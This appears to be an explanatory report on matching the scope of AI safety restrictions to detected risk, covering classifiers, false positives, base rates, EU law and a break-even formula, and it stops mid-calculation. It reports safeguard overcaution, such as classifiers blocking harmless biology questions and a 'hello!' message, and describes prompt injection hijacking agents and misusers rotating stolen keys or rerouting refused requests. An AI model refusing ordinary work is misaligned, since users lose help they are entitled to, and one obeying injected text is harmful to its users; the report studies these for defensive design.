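# Matching the scope of a safety restriction to the scope of the detected risk in deployed AI systems

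## What a safety action can restrict, and the two ways its scope can be wrong

Companies that run AI assistants monitor how people use them and intervene when a request or an action looks dangerous. Every intervention restricts something, and the operator (whoever runs the deployed system) decides how much to restrict. That amount is the scope of the safety action, which engineers often call its "blast radius".

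Suppose a general-purpose assistant edits images, searches the web, writes code and answers tax questions. A user uploads a photograph of a co-worker and asks for a version without clothes, and an automated check catches the request. The operator can withhold that one picture, switch off the photo-editing tool or all image generation for this user, end the conversation, or suspend the account. If it only withholds the picture, the user can rephrase the request and try again a minute later. If it suspends the account, the attempts stop, at least until the user opens another account, but the user also loses harmless uses such as help with taxes.

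### The levels of scope

The narrowest safety action restricts a single response. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes automated checks on the wording of a request, then on any image the user supplies, then on the finished picture. A failure at any check blocks that picture.

The next level is the tool, a function that the model can call to do something beyond writing text, such as browsing the web or running code. OpenAI's optional *Lockdown Mode* shows that an operator can restrict tools selectively. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages and disables agent mode, but leaves image generation on. These limits make it harder for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or file that hijack the assistant) to send private data out. Users and workspace administrators switch the mode on themselves, so it is an example of a tool-level restriction but not a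 response to a detected risk.

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images or voice. In January 2026, after a worldwide outcry over sexualised pictures of women and children made with the chatbot Grok, the social media platform X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. The measures DW reported applied only to images, and they blocked certain kinds of image rather than the whole modality.

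A session is one conversation or one agent task, from its start until someone closes it or opens a new one. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation after persistent abuse. The user can't send any more messages in that conversation, but can continue others or start a new one immediately. Anthropic built the feature mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare, and it would do little to stop a determined misuser, who could simply start again.

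An account covers everything one user does with the service. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, among other reasons. An organisation is the level above the account, and may be a firm with many staff or a business that serves thousands of people through its own product built on the model. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for such businesses, an organisation whose traffic repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds first receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the whole organisation's access to GPT-5. This can cut off people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic has a procedure for users whose own account is in good standing while an organisation they belong to is on hold.

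At the widest level, a restriction applies to all users. On 12 June 2026, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, though its other models stayed available. Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later.

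These seven levels vary in both how much of the product stops working and how many people are affected, so they don't fall in a simple order from narrow to wide. For example, X removed a few image functions for everyone, including paying subscribers, whereas a suspension removes everything for one person. Anyone who complains that an operator "restricted too much" therefore needs to specify whether they mean too much of the product or too many people.

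### Classifiers, and what goes wrong after them

No company could have people read every conversation as it happens, so a classifier usually makes the first judgement. A classifier is an automated system, separate from the main model, that assesses whether a request, response or action is dangerous. Classifiers differ in what they examine. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added some that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other automated systems look for patterns across several conversations that wouldn't be visible at any single moment.

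An operator can restrict something other than what its classifier examines. OpenAI's image checks examine one picture at a time, but OpenAI uses the results as one of its signals of ongoing misuse, and in some cases of ongoing misuse it suspends the account. Even with an accurate classifier, the operator still has to decide whether to extend the restriction from the flagged picture to the account.

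A false positive is harmless activity that a classifier flags as dangerous, such as a nurse asking what dose of a painkiller is lethal. Collateral loss is legitimate use that a safety action prevents or degrades, like the tax help in the opening example. The two overlap but are not the same. The classifier correctly flagged the user who asked for the nude picture, but the suspension also took away his legitimate use. The nurse loses one answer if the operator restricts a single response, and her whole account if the operator suspends it. A wider scope means each false positive does more harm, even if the classifier makes no more of them.

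OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of a model with strong hacking abilities, warned users that safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

Leakage is harmful use that gets through after a safety action. Some of it comes by the same route the action was meant to block. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, the model in its ordinary mode made 685 that an automated grader judged to violate policy. The check on finished images caught 598 of them and the check on prompts caught another 60, which left 27, or 3.9%. In the slower "thinking" mode, the model produced forbidden pictures far less often, but the checks missed a larger share of them, 58 of 464, or 12.5%. These rates come from deliberate attacks and don't measure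 how common such pictures are in ordinary use.

Some leakage comes through routes the restriction doesn't cover, so improving the classifier on the covered route doesn't reduce it. Before the January measures on image editing, X had limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, but TechSpot pointed out that anyone could still generate images in the separate Grok app. Account blocks can have the same weakness. OpenAI tells businesses that blocking one of their end users works only if that person cannot simply register again.

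A dual-use request can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and its content alone does not show which. Such a request seems to have been the main reason for the Fable 5 shutdown. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood the concern to be that users could get around the model's safeguards essentially by asking it to read a body of code and fix any flaws. A programmer might ask for that before every release, and an intruder could use the same findings to break in. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same and that defenders relied on this ability daily. Its opponents did not publish their evidence with the order, so only Anthropic's side is available in any detail.

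A restriction can be broader than the risk, which causes collateral loss, or narrower, which causes leakage. A single action can cause both. Suspending an account stops the owner's harmless work but hardly slows the harmful work if a new account takes two minutes to open.

### Strength and duration

An operator chooses the scope, strength and duration of a safety action, and people often conflate the three. Strength is how severely the action affects whatever it covers. The mildest option is only to monitor. The operator can also delay an answer while it checks further, downgrade the service (for instance, by handing the request to a weaker model), or block outright. Duration is how long the action lasts.

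An operator can vary the strength of a restriction without changing its scope. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes doing this for sessions. The system keeps a running risk score for the conversation. Once the score crosses a threshold, the system warns the user and asks what the request is for. It then adds friction, such as extra confirmations or a login step, before moving the conversation to a more conservative model or stricter instructions. It ends the session only if the risk persists. All four steps apply to the same conversation, but they burden the user to very different degrees.

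Duration also varies. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an end user of a business's product can temporarily lose access to certain models, and can appeal if they need it back before a seven-day period ends. For high-confidence violations covered by its general safety guide, OpenAI blocks an end user's identifier completely and states that it currently has no way to unblock one. The two restrictions are close to identical in scope and strength, but a mistaken one lasts up to a week in the first case and has no end date in the second.

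Much of what operators now do to accounts falls between monitoring and blocking. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules, and remove the filters after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with an adjustable boundary, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests when the user has a high-risk flag. Both measures apply to a whole account but leave most of it usable.

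A mild action with a wide scope can disrupt users less than a harsh one with a narrow scope. For example, when an account has recently sent many potentially risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on every request the account sends to two of the GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. Answers that pass are delayed but unchanged, and in some cases the user can retry with a faster, less capable model instead of waiting. The checks end once the temporary period has run out and the account's recent activity no longer meets the criteria.

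In a hypothetical week, a user sends 200 requests, and 20 of them run code and save half an hour of work each. An account-wide check that delays every request by 30 seconds adds 100 minutes of waiting, while a hard block on the code tool loses the user ten hours. If the check also wrongly stops one request in fifty, and each of those four lost answers was worth half an hour too, the total for the wide measure rises to 3 hours 40 minutes, still well under half the total for the narrow one. With no wrongful stops, the delay would have to reach three minutes per request for the two totals to be equal. In a spoken conversation, however, even a 30-second delay would make the assistant useless. This arithmetic leaves out the harm that each measure prevents, which has to be weighed against the lost time.

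Even monitoring alone has drawbacks when it covers everyone. To study and counter attempts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic required customers to accept 30-day retention of their data, and acknowledged that this had "real costs for us with customers".

### An early list of the options

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early systematic account of what a developer can restrict after release. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, and borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. They sorted the options into five categories:

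- user-based restrictions, which block particular people or groups, or keep access open only for an approved list;
- access frequency limits, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- capability or feature restrictions, among them filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can take into account, and removing the option to fine-tune (retrain) it;
- use case restrictions, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or limits on the tools a model can use;
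- shutdown, from withdrawing a model from the market to destroying it.

Developers can combine these restrictions. In one of the paper's imagined incidents, people use agents built on a company's model to destabilise a small country's government. The company cuts the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except customers on a pre-approved list, such as emergency services. In another, attackers have learned to defeat a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but the attackers could break into those accounts and carry on from there. Because of this potential leakage, the company withdraws the model completely.

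The paper also gives a practical reason for having a range of options. Customers come to depend on a model, so a developer whose only remedy is shutdown has strong reasons to delay using it. Narrower measures make it easier to act as a precaution. This argument has held up, since many more people now rely on these systems. It applies only to models that the developer still controls, because nobody can enforce such restrictions on a model whose weights are public.

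O'Brien and colleagues were preparing for catastrophes, and they categorize restrictions more by the kind of control an operator uses than by how widely it applies. In the terms used above, a frequency limit describes a restriction's strength, and an operator could apply it to one account or to everyone. The categories don't separately cover the single response or the session, two levels that matter daily in a chat product. The paper lists output filtering and session resets under capability restrictions, but the resets are meant to limit how much a model can remember, not to close a conversation because something dangerous happened in it.

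Later work based on actual incidents classifies restrictions differently. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the reported responses from 9,705 incident entries, each represented by one news article. They divide restrictions imposed after an incident into those on the system or its features and those on its use in a particular context, region or sector, such as OpenAI's blocking of ChatGPT in Italy after a regulator's order in 2023. Neither group separates out restrictions on a single response or session, which is unsurprising because news articles seldom report a withheld answer. Popchanovska and colleagues also leave open whether the responses they recorded reduced any harm. Besides knowing what it could switch off, an operator handling a flagged request needs to know which level of scope fits the evidence it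 has, and what the consequences of a mismatch would be and for whom.

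## Working out how far the detected risk extends

A flag shows only that some text, picture or action scored above a classifier's threshold. The operator still has to find out what caused the danger and where else it could appear. Suppose an assistant is summarising a supplier's web page when it tries to email the user's contact list to a stranger, and a classifier stops the email. The user may have asked for this, the page may contain hidden instructions, or a thief may be using the account. Stopping the email is right whatever the cause, but suspending the user makes sense only if the user wanted the email sent. If the page caused it, the next user whose assistant opens that page will face the same risk.

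### What the evidence is about

Most flags are evidence about one piece of content, which supports withholding one response. A wider restriction needs evidence from outside that content. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus could spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that such research can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, so the subject alone did not show what the applicant intended. Anthropic looked further because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, hid that they were in regions Anthropic does not serve, and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned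 the associated accounts only after finding this evidence.

If the danger came from something the model read, such as a web page, a file or a connector (a link to an outside service like a mailbox or database), the restriction belongs on that source. The operator can remove the file from the session or stop the browsing tool from opening the page. Evidence that the same page has hijacked other people's sessions would justify blocking it for everyone, without restricting any account. Restricting the user's account is justified only if there are signs that the user planted the malicious instructions, for instance by uploading a slightly altered file after each block.

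Evidence about a capability comes from testing the model, so it supports restricting a subject, tool or modality for everyone who uses that model, but gives no grounds for acting against a particular account. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to significant risk, so it answers biology questions that Fable 5 does not. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, so it hands dual-use biology requests to the older model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. An operator would need test results for another model or a neighbouring subject before extending such a restriction to it.

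A person's harmful intent carries over from one session to the next, so good evidence of it supports restricting the account. A single session seldom contains such evidence. Anthropic found that people writing weapons software split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose. A Russian buyer evading European trade controls sent requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, each mundane. People who openly state a harmful purpose are often less sophisticated.

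Extending a restriction from one account to several requires evidence that the same people control them. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, and the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine blocked that legitimate work, but the team could have continued the drone project from any account left open.

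A stolen account needs a different response, because the owner is a victim. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys (the passwords that programs use to call a model), rotating among them so that his traffic blended in with the owners'. An operator that judged only by the requests would have blamed the owners. A sudden change in an account's location, volume or subject matter is a reason to cancel the key and end open sessions. If several of one firm's keys turn up in the same campaign, the operator has reason to replace all of that firm's keys.

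An account may also have more than one user. Anthropic investigated an account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them produced the grant application in about an hour. Reselling access justified closing the account, but the application provided no evidence about the other customers' intent.

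If anyone can exploit a flaw, a single case can support a restriction on all users. The operator should first reproduce the exploit from a fresh account, in case it depended on one user's settings or history. It should also check whether the exploit yields anything dangerous that people could not easily get elsewhere. If the flaw is serious, the operator can justify blocking the exploit or the tool it relies on. To justify withdrawing the whole model, the operator needs evidence that narrower fixes have failed or would take too long, and must judge how severe the flaw is.

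The dispute over Fable 5's shutdown was partly about whether such a flaw existed. Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security and said she was not paid for her opinion. In an Atlantic article that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted, she said that Fable had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues but fixed the code when asked, and that some manual steps followed. She called this "the model working as intended". Like Anthropic, she objected that defenders needed such models. The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* reported her warning that a ban would hurt defenders more than attackers. On her account, the evidence showed a dual-use capability that Anthropic had released on purpose.

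### Text the user never typed

Operators can blame users for text they did not write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, connectors, search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Checking all of it is sensible because hidden instructions arrive by these routes, but a flag on a user's account may concern a web page that their assistant happened to open.

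Mike Famulare, who studies disease modelling at an institute within the Gates Foundation, had an extreme version of this problem when Fable 5 came out. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that the classifier flagged the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one in which his only input was "hello!". Anthropic had said that its safeguards triggered in less than five percent of sessions on average.

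Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code-review software, summarised Famulare's explanation. Claude Code, the programming tool he used, sends background text with every request, including the names of connected data servers. One of his servers had "Global Burden of Disease" in its name, and he concluded that the classifier was reacting to text like this. He could not inspect the classifier, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

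If he was right, a few labels triggered a new flag on his account every time he started work. A single message can also cause repeated flags. Anthropic notes that a user who switches back to Fable 5 after a fallback may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation, and that editing the message often helps. An operator that counts each of these flags as a separate offence can record many offences that have a single cause. It would be better to count each distinct piece of text once, and to add it to the user's record only if the user wrote it.

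With AI agents, even knowing where information came from may not show who is responsible for an action. *AttriGuard* (2026) proposes a defence that checks whether the user's request or outside text caused an agent's action, instead of whether the outside text looks malicious. This can catch a web page that steers an agent without a recognisable command. However, an honest task may also depend on outside text. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice and the agent looks up her account number, that number has to influence the payment, even though the user chose to pay Alice.

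In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a score that some defences use to detect attacks, which measures how strongly outside text influenced an agent's action. In each of 24 constructed cases, they kept the user's permission and the agent's action the same and changed only whether a necessary detail came from the user or from a legitimate tool. When the detail came from the tool, the score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with one the user had not authorised.

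In tests, the AttriGuard defence blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The test cases were built to isolate this problem, so they don't show how often it occurs in practice. But the results give operators good reason to compare an agent's action with the user's request before treating outside influence as an attack.

### Tracing a failure to the turns that caused it

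In a long conversation, the danger may come from an earlier turn than the one that sets off the classifier. A user can set up a harmless-looking story in the third message and then, in the tenth, ask for something that depends on it. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) presents a way to find the user turns responsible.

The MTAG-Probe study assembled 4,167 conversations, mostly synthetic, some of which ended in an unsafe response. In the unsafe ones, it replaced a suspect turn or phrase with neutral text, left the rest of the user's side unchanged, and had the model answer again. It treated a fall in the unsafe score of at least 0.40 as strong evidence that the replaced text was a cause, and a fall of between 0.25 and 0.40 as weak evidence. It then used these results to train MTAG-Probe, a smaller model that picks out the responsible turns directly.

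MTAG-Probe scored 63.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed turns and wrongly blamed ones. A separate language model acting as a safety judge scored 39.5, and the model that had given the unsafe answer scored 35.6 when asked to explain that answer. Subramanian and colleagues also deleted up to 15% of the user's words, choosing those that MTAG-Probe ranked as most responsible, and replayed the conversations. This turned 84.3% of the unsafe final answers into safe ones. Of the two models that judged the replays, one rated 99 of the 182 original answers as unsafe and the other rated 51, but the share that became safe was the same for both.

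The false attributions matter more for anyone deciding whether to act against a user. In conversations with no annotated evidence of a cause, MTAG-Probe flagged some of the user's text as the cause 28.7% of the time. The two language models did so 94.7% and 99.3% of the time, so an operator that asks an ordinary language model which turn was the cause will nearly always be given one, even when there is none. On 587 harmless conversations about sensitive-sounding subjects, MTAG-Probe's rate rose to 42.2%. It also became much worse at finding the right turns when the researchers paraphrased them.

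MTAG-Probe can attribute a failure only to the user, even when a search result or one of the model's own earlier answers caused it. Two methods for agents can test any step of a run. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step, reruns everything after it, and attributes the failure to that step if any of several replacements turns the failure into a success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent redo a step and measures how far the range of outcomes shifts. Both were designed to diagnose failed runs, but an operator could use the same approach to set the scope of a restriction. If removing one file makes the danger disappear, the operator can delete the file and let the session continue. If the danger remains when only the user's messages are left, the cause is in those messages, though the user may have meant no harm. Rerunning a session takes time, so these methods suit later reviews better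 than immediate decisions.

### Why most flagged users are harmless

A user who did write the flagged text is still probably not malicious, because malicious users are rare. Imagine a service with 1,000,000 accounts: 100 belong to malicious users, 2,000 to biologists and 997,900 to ordinary users. Each account sends 100 requests a week. The classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary users' requests and 5% of biologists' requests. It flags each malicious user at least three times.

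An ordinary user has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, of going a week without a flag. The other 9.5%, about 95,000 of the 997,900 ordinary users, get at least one. A biologist avoids flags with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so 1,988 of the 2,000 biologists get at least one. Adding the 100 malicious users gives about 97,100 flagged accounts, of which 1 in 970 is malicious. An operator that suspended accounts after one flag would suspend nearly a tenth of its users every week.

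The obvious remedy is to wait for three flags. To find the chance that an ordinary user gets three or more, subtract the chances of getting none, one and two from 1:

1 − (0.999¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.001² × 0.999⁹⁸) ≈ 0.00015

About 150 ordinary users reach three flags. (The 4,950 in the calculation is the number of ways to choose two requests out of 100.) For a biologist, the same calculation with 0.05 in place of 0.001 and 0.95 in place of 0.999 gives a probability of 0.88, so 1,763 biologists reach three flags. If the service had no biologists and ordinary users took their place, 100 of the 250 accounts with three flags would be malicious, or 40%.

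| Group | Accounts | At least one flag | At least three flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 997,900 | 95,008 | 150 |
| Biologists | 2,000 | 1,988 | 1,763 |
| Malicious users | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 97,096 | 2,013 |

With the biologists included, the three-flag rule picks out 2,013 accounts, of which 100, about 5%, are malicious. Biologists make up 0.2% of the users but 88% of the accounts picked out.

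The numbers in this example are invented, but tests of real detectors show the same effect. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) works through a case where only 44% of flagged queries are malicious, even though 8 of every 100 queries are malicious, a far higher share than in the example above. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector that ranked an attacked run above a harmless one about 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were attacks, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, only 1 alert in 250 would be true. The mix of harmless cases mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, as it does in the example of the biologists.

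### When false flags share a cause

Repeated flags are strong evidence of intent only if the errors are independent, meaning that one false flag does not make another more likely for the same user. A user's profession makes the errors dependent, because someone who works on viruses on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday, and the classifier will make the same mistake both times.

An analyst who didn't know about the biologists could badly underestimate how many harmless accounts reach three flags. Averaged over all harmless users, the false-positive rate in the example is 0.11% per request. If the errors were independent at that rate, about 200 harmless accounts would reach three flags, and a third of the accounts above the threshold would be malicious. In the example, about 1,900 harmless accounts actually reach three flags.

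Classifier errors can cluster strongly by subject. In a small test from around the model's launch, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5. The classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 in virology. It blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. A biology teacher would therefore have had far more blocked requests on record than a philosophy teacher with equally innocent intentions.

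*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and that the classifier has a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. A flag from inside this margin is a reason to withhold one answer, but it is almost no evidence about the person who asked. If the operator later uses the same flags to decide whether to suspend users, it treats precautionary blocks as evidence of misconduct.

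An update in August 2026 cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. If the false-positive rate for the biologists in the example fell by as much, from 5% to 0.75%, only about 80 of them would reach three flags, and the malicious share would rise from 5% to 30%. Working biologists probably gained less from the real update, because it mainly helped with everyday health and educational questions, and Fable 5 still routes dual-use research requests to a weaker model.

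Raising the threshold is another option. At ten flags a week, about 56 biologists remain in the example, and 64% of the remaining accounts are malicious if every attacker also reaches ten. But an attacker who stops at nine would be missed, and a scientist in Famulare's position would exceed almost any threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a related limit for monitors that score whole sessions or agent runs. If a certain share of harmless runs gets the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will have a false-positive rate of at least that share.

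Heavy use also produces repeated flags, even when it is harmless. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a monitor on harmless sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which gave it many chances to raise a false flag. At the ordinary false-flag rate of 0.1%, a programmer whose agent sends 10,000 requests a week can expect about ten false flags a week. Dividing flags by requests corrects for this, but it would let an attacker hide a few harmful requests among thousands of harmless ones.

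### Signals that can separate biologists from attackers

Since the biologists and the attackers ask about similar things, an operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the subject. One source is how the account was created. The reseller account behind the orthopoxvirus application had a randomly generated email address, and Anthropic traced its logins to proxies shared with accounts it had already banned. Another is how the user responds to a block. A biologist may complain or accept the weaker model's answer, whereas the chikungunya platform's developer built a system to send refused requests elsewhere. Deliberate vagueness can also be a warning, as when a researcher told Claude to obscure a toxin's identity in official progress reports.

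None of these signs is conclusive. Many honest people use private email services or hide their location, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. Institutional links also pick up legitimate work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Verified access avoids some of this guesswork by checking people's identity and purpose in advance.

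A further signal helps most if it is rare among the harmless users the classifier already flags. Suppose a signal appears in 80% of malicious accounts and 2% of harmless ones. Among the 2,013 accounts with three flags, it picks out 80 attackers, about 35 biologists and 3 ordinary users, so two thirds of the selected accounts are malicious. If 20% of biologists show the same signal, perhaps because many connect through a university's private network, it picks out about 353 of them and the malicious share drops to 18%.

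People can then examine the remaining accounts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that in practice, human review capacity determines where operators set their thresholds. No team could properly review 97,000 accounts a week, but a large company could manage 2,000. If the company suspended those 2,000 without reviewing them, it would shut out 19 harmless users for every malicious one.

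## Weighing collateral loss against leakage

Whether stopping one malicious user justifies 19 wrongful suspensions depends on what that user was going to do. Few people would accept the suspensions to stop some spam, but many would accept them to stop an attack with a virus, particularly if the 19 soon got their accounts back.

Regulators, courts and online services have long relied on a few principles in such cases. These principles can lead to restrictions of different scope for the same flag. A short calculation, the break-even rule, helps explain when each principle is right.

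### Principles for choosing a scope

The most widely accepted principle, which comes from human-rights law, is to use the least restrictive measure that works. The United Nations Human Rights Committee holds that a state restricting expression must choose the least intrusive instrument that could achieve its purpose and keep the restriction proportionate to the interest it protects. These requirements bind states, but Kaye (2018), then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended that companies apply human-rights standards at every stage of their operations. In *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, includes both tests in its account of a proportionate measure.

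*Content Moderation Remedies* (Goldman, 2021) draws two working rules from this principle for websites that publish users' posts. Where possible, a site should act against the individual item rather than the account, because account restrictions cause unexpected collateral damage. It should also act locally before acting globally, for instance by hiding a post only in the country where it is illegal.

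The words "that works" allow the operator to choose a wider restriction if a user can get round a refusal in a minute. But most measures work only partly. If withholding an answer stops 60% of the harm and suspending the account stops 90%, the operator can't use the principle to decide whether stopping the additional 30% justifies the suspension.

Where a fault could cause grave and permanent harm, engineers often stop the system first and investigate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues cite emergency shutdowns in nuclear plants, financial markets and lifts. They suggest automatic triggers for failures that develop quickly, and human decisions for cases that need careful thought. The argument for containing first is that an operator can undo a mistaken account suspension but not the release of a pathogen.

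American courts reason similarly when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before anyone has proved a violation. The claimant must be likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and the court also weighs the hardship to both sides and the public interest. Goldman uses this comparison to argue that a service that is unsure whether a violation occurred should choose milder remedies. The comparison also shows that a service need not wait for proof before acting.

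A restriction can also do permanent harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries the sudden loss of a model could cause deaths, so an operator can't assume that a broad restriction is always the safe default.

Gradual escalation starts from the opposite presumption. Goldman takes the idea from John Braithwaite, a scholar of regulation, who pictured sanctions as a pyramid. A regulator begins with persuasion, moves to a warning and then to civil and criminal penalties, and revokes the company's licence only if these fail. Braithwaite applied this even to a nuclear operator that flouts its legal obligations and puts thousands of lives at risk.

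The case for warning people is that many stop when told to, and those who carry on have given evidence about themselves. Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network and one of Goldman's examples, asked people to reconsider comments that looked unkind. In the company's early American tests, one in five people who were asked edited their comment.

Goldman notes that escalation works only on people who will come back and who want to stay. It does nothing about someone who causes the harm at once and never returns, or who returns under a new identity. Chatbot users can often change identity overnight, unlike nuclear operators.

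The remaining principle is that the restriction should apply to the person, because someone with a harmful purpose still has it after a refusal, and for dual-use requests, purpose is the only difference between an attacker and a scientist. Uber and Lyft applied this idea across companies when they created a shared blocklist of drivers accused of sexual or physical abuse. Restricting a person requires good evidence about that person, which a few flags seldom provide.

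### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the Council of the EU's text of the Digital Services Act, Article 14(4) requires online services to enforce their own rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard to the rights and interests of everyone involved. It does not specify which scope of restriction is proportionate in a given case.

Article 23 is more specific. Online platforms must suspend people who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. The platform has to judge each case separately and consider at least these circumstances:

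- the number of illegal items within a given period;
- their share of everything the person provided in that period;
- the gravity of the misuse and its consequences;
- the person's intention, where the platform can identify it.

Requiring both the number and the share is a sensible way to handle heavy users, because the share protects an honest programmer while the number still counts against an attacker who pads his record with harmless requests. The word "manifestly" also protects a biologist with a long record of flags for questions about viral immunity. Nobody can tell from reading such a question that it is illegal, so the biologist would not meet the test.

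However, Article 23 probably doesn't bind an ordinary chatbot, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request, and a private conversation reaches nobody but the user. Article 23 applies more clearly to pictures that people make with Grok and then post on X.

Article 14 covers more services, including search engines. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, and that breaches of the Digital Services Act can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The designation adds duties, such as assessing systemic risks, that apply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission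 Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that both the Commission and OpenAI, in its reports, have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general search-engine obligations since 2024. But the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because a conversation need not involve a web search, and how far the Act applies to the chat function is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging.

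An operator outside the Act's reach could still use the four circumstances in Article 23 as a checklist. The compulsory warning is harder to adopt because, although it suits a spammer, it would give someone building a weapon time to move to another account.

### The break-even rule

Neither these principles nor the two articles offer a way to compare a lost account with a prevented harm, but research on computer intrusion does. Disconnecting a company's mail server may stop an intruder, but it also cuts off the company's email. Researchers who design automated responses to break-ins therefore compare the two harms, so that the system disconnects the server only if doing so is expected to prevent more damage than it causes.

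The same comparison works for a flagged user and two possible actions, one narrow and one broad. It needs the following quantities:

- p, the probability that the user is malicious;
- H, the harm that a malicious user would do if nobody intervened;
- Ln and Lb, the shares of that harm that leak under the narrow and the broad action;
- Cn and Cb, the costs of the narrow and the broad action to an innocent user.

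Harm and cost have to be in the same unit, which here is the loss of one useful answer. The expected loss under each action is the harm that leaks if the user is malicious plus the collateral loss if the user is innocent, each multiplied by its probability:

Narrow action: p × Ln × H + (1 − p) × Cn

Broad action: p × Lb × H + (1 − p) × Cb

The broad action is better when its expected loss is smaller. Putting the harm on one side and the costs on the other gives:

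p × (Ln − Lb) × H > (1 − p) × (Cb − Cn)

On the left is the extra harm that the broad action prevents, and on the right is the extra collateral loss that it causes. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by (Ln − Lb) × H produces the break-even rule:

p / (1 − p) > (Cb − Cn) / ((Ln − Lb) × H)

The left side is now the odds that the user is malicious. The division is valid only if the broad action leaks less than the narrow one. If both leak equally, the broad action prevents no additional harm, so the operator should always choose the action with less collateral loss, as the least-restrictive principle requires.

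Suppose the narrow action is to refuse one answer, so Cn = 1. The broad action is to suspend the account for two weeks. The user would have received 100 useful answers a week, so Cb = 200. The refusal lets through 40% of the harm and the suspension lets through 10%, so Ln − Lb = 0.3.

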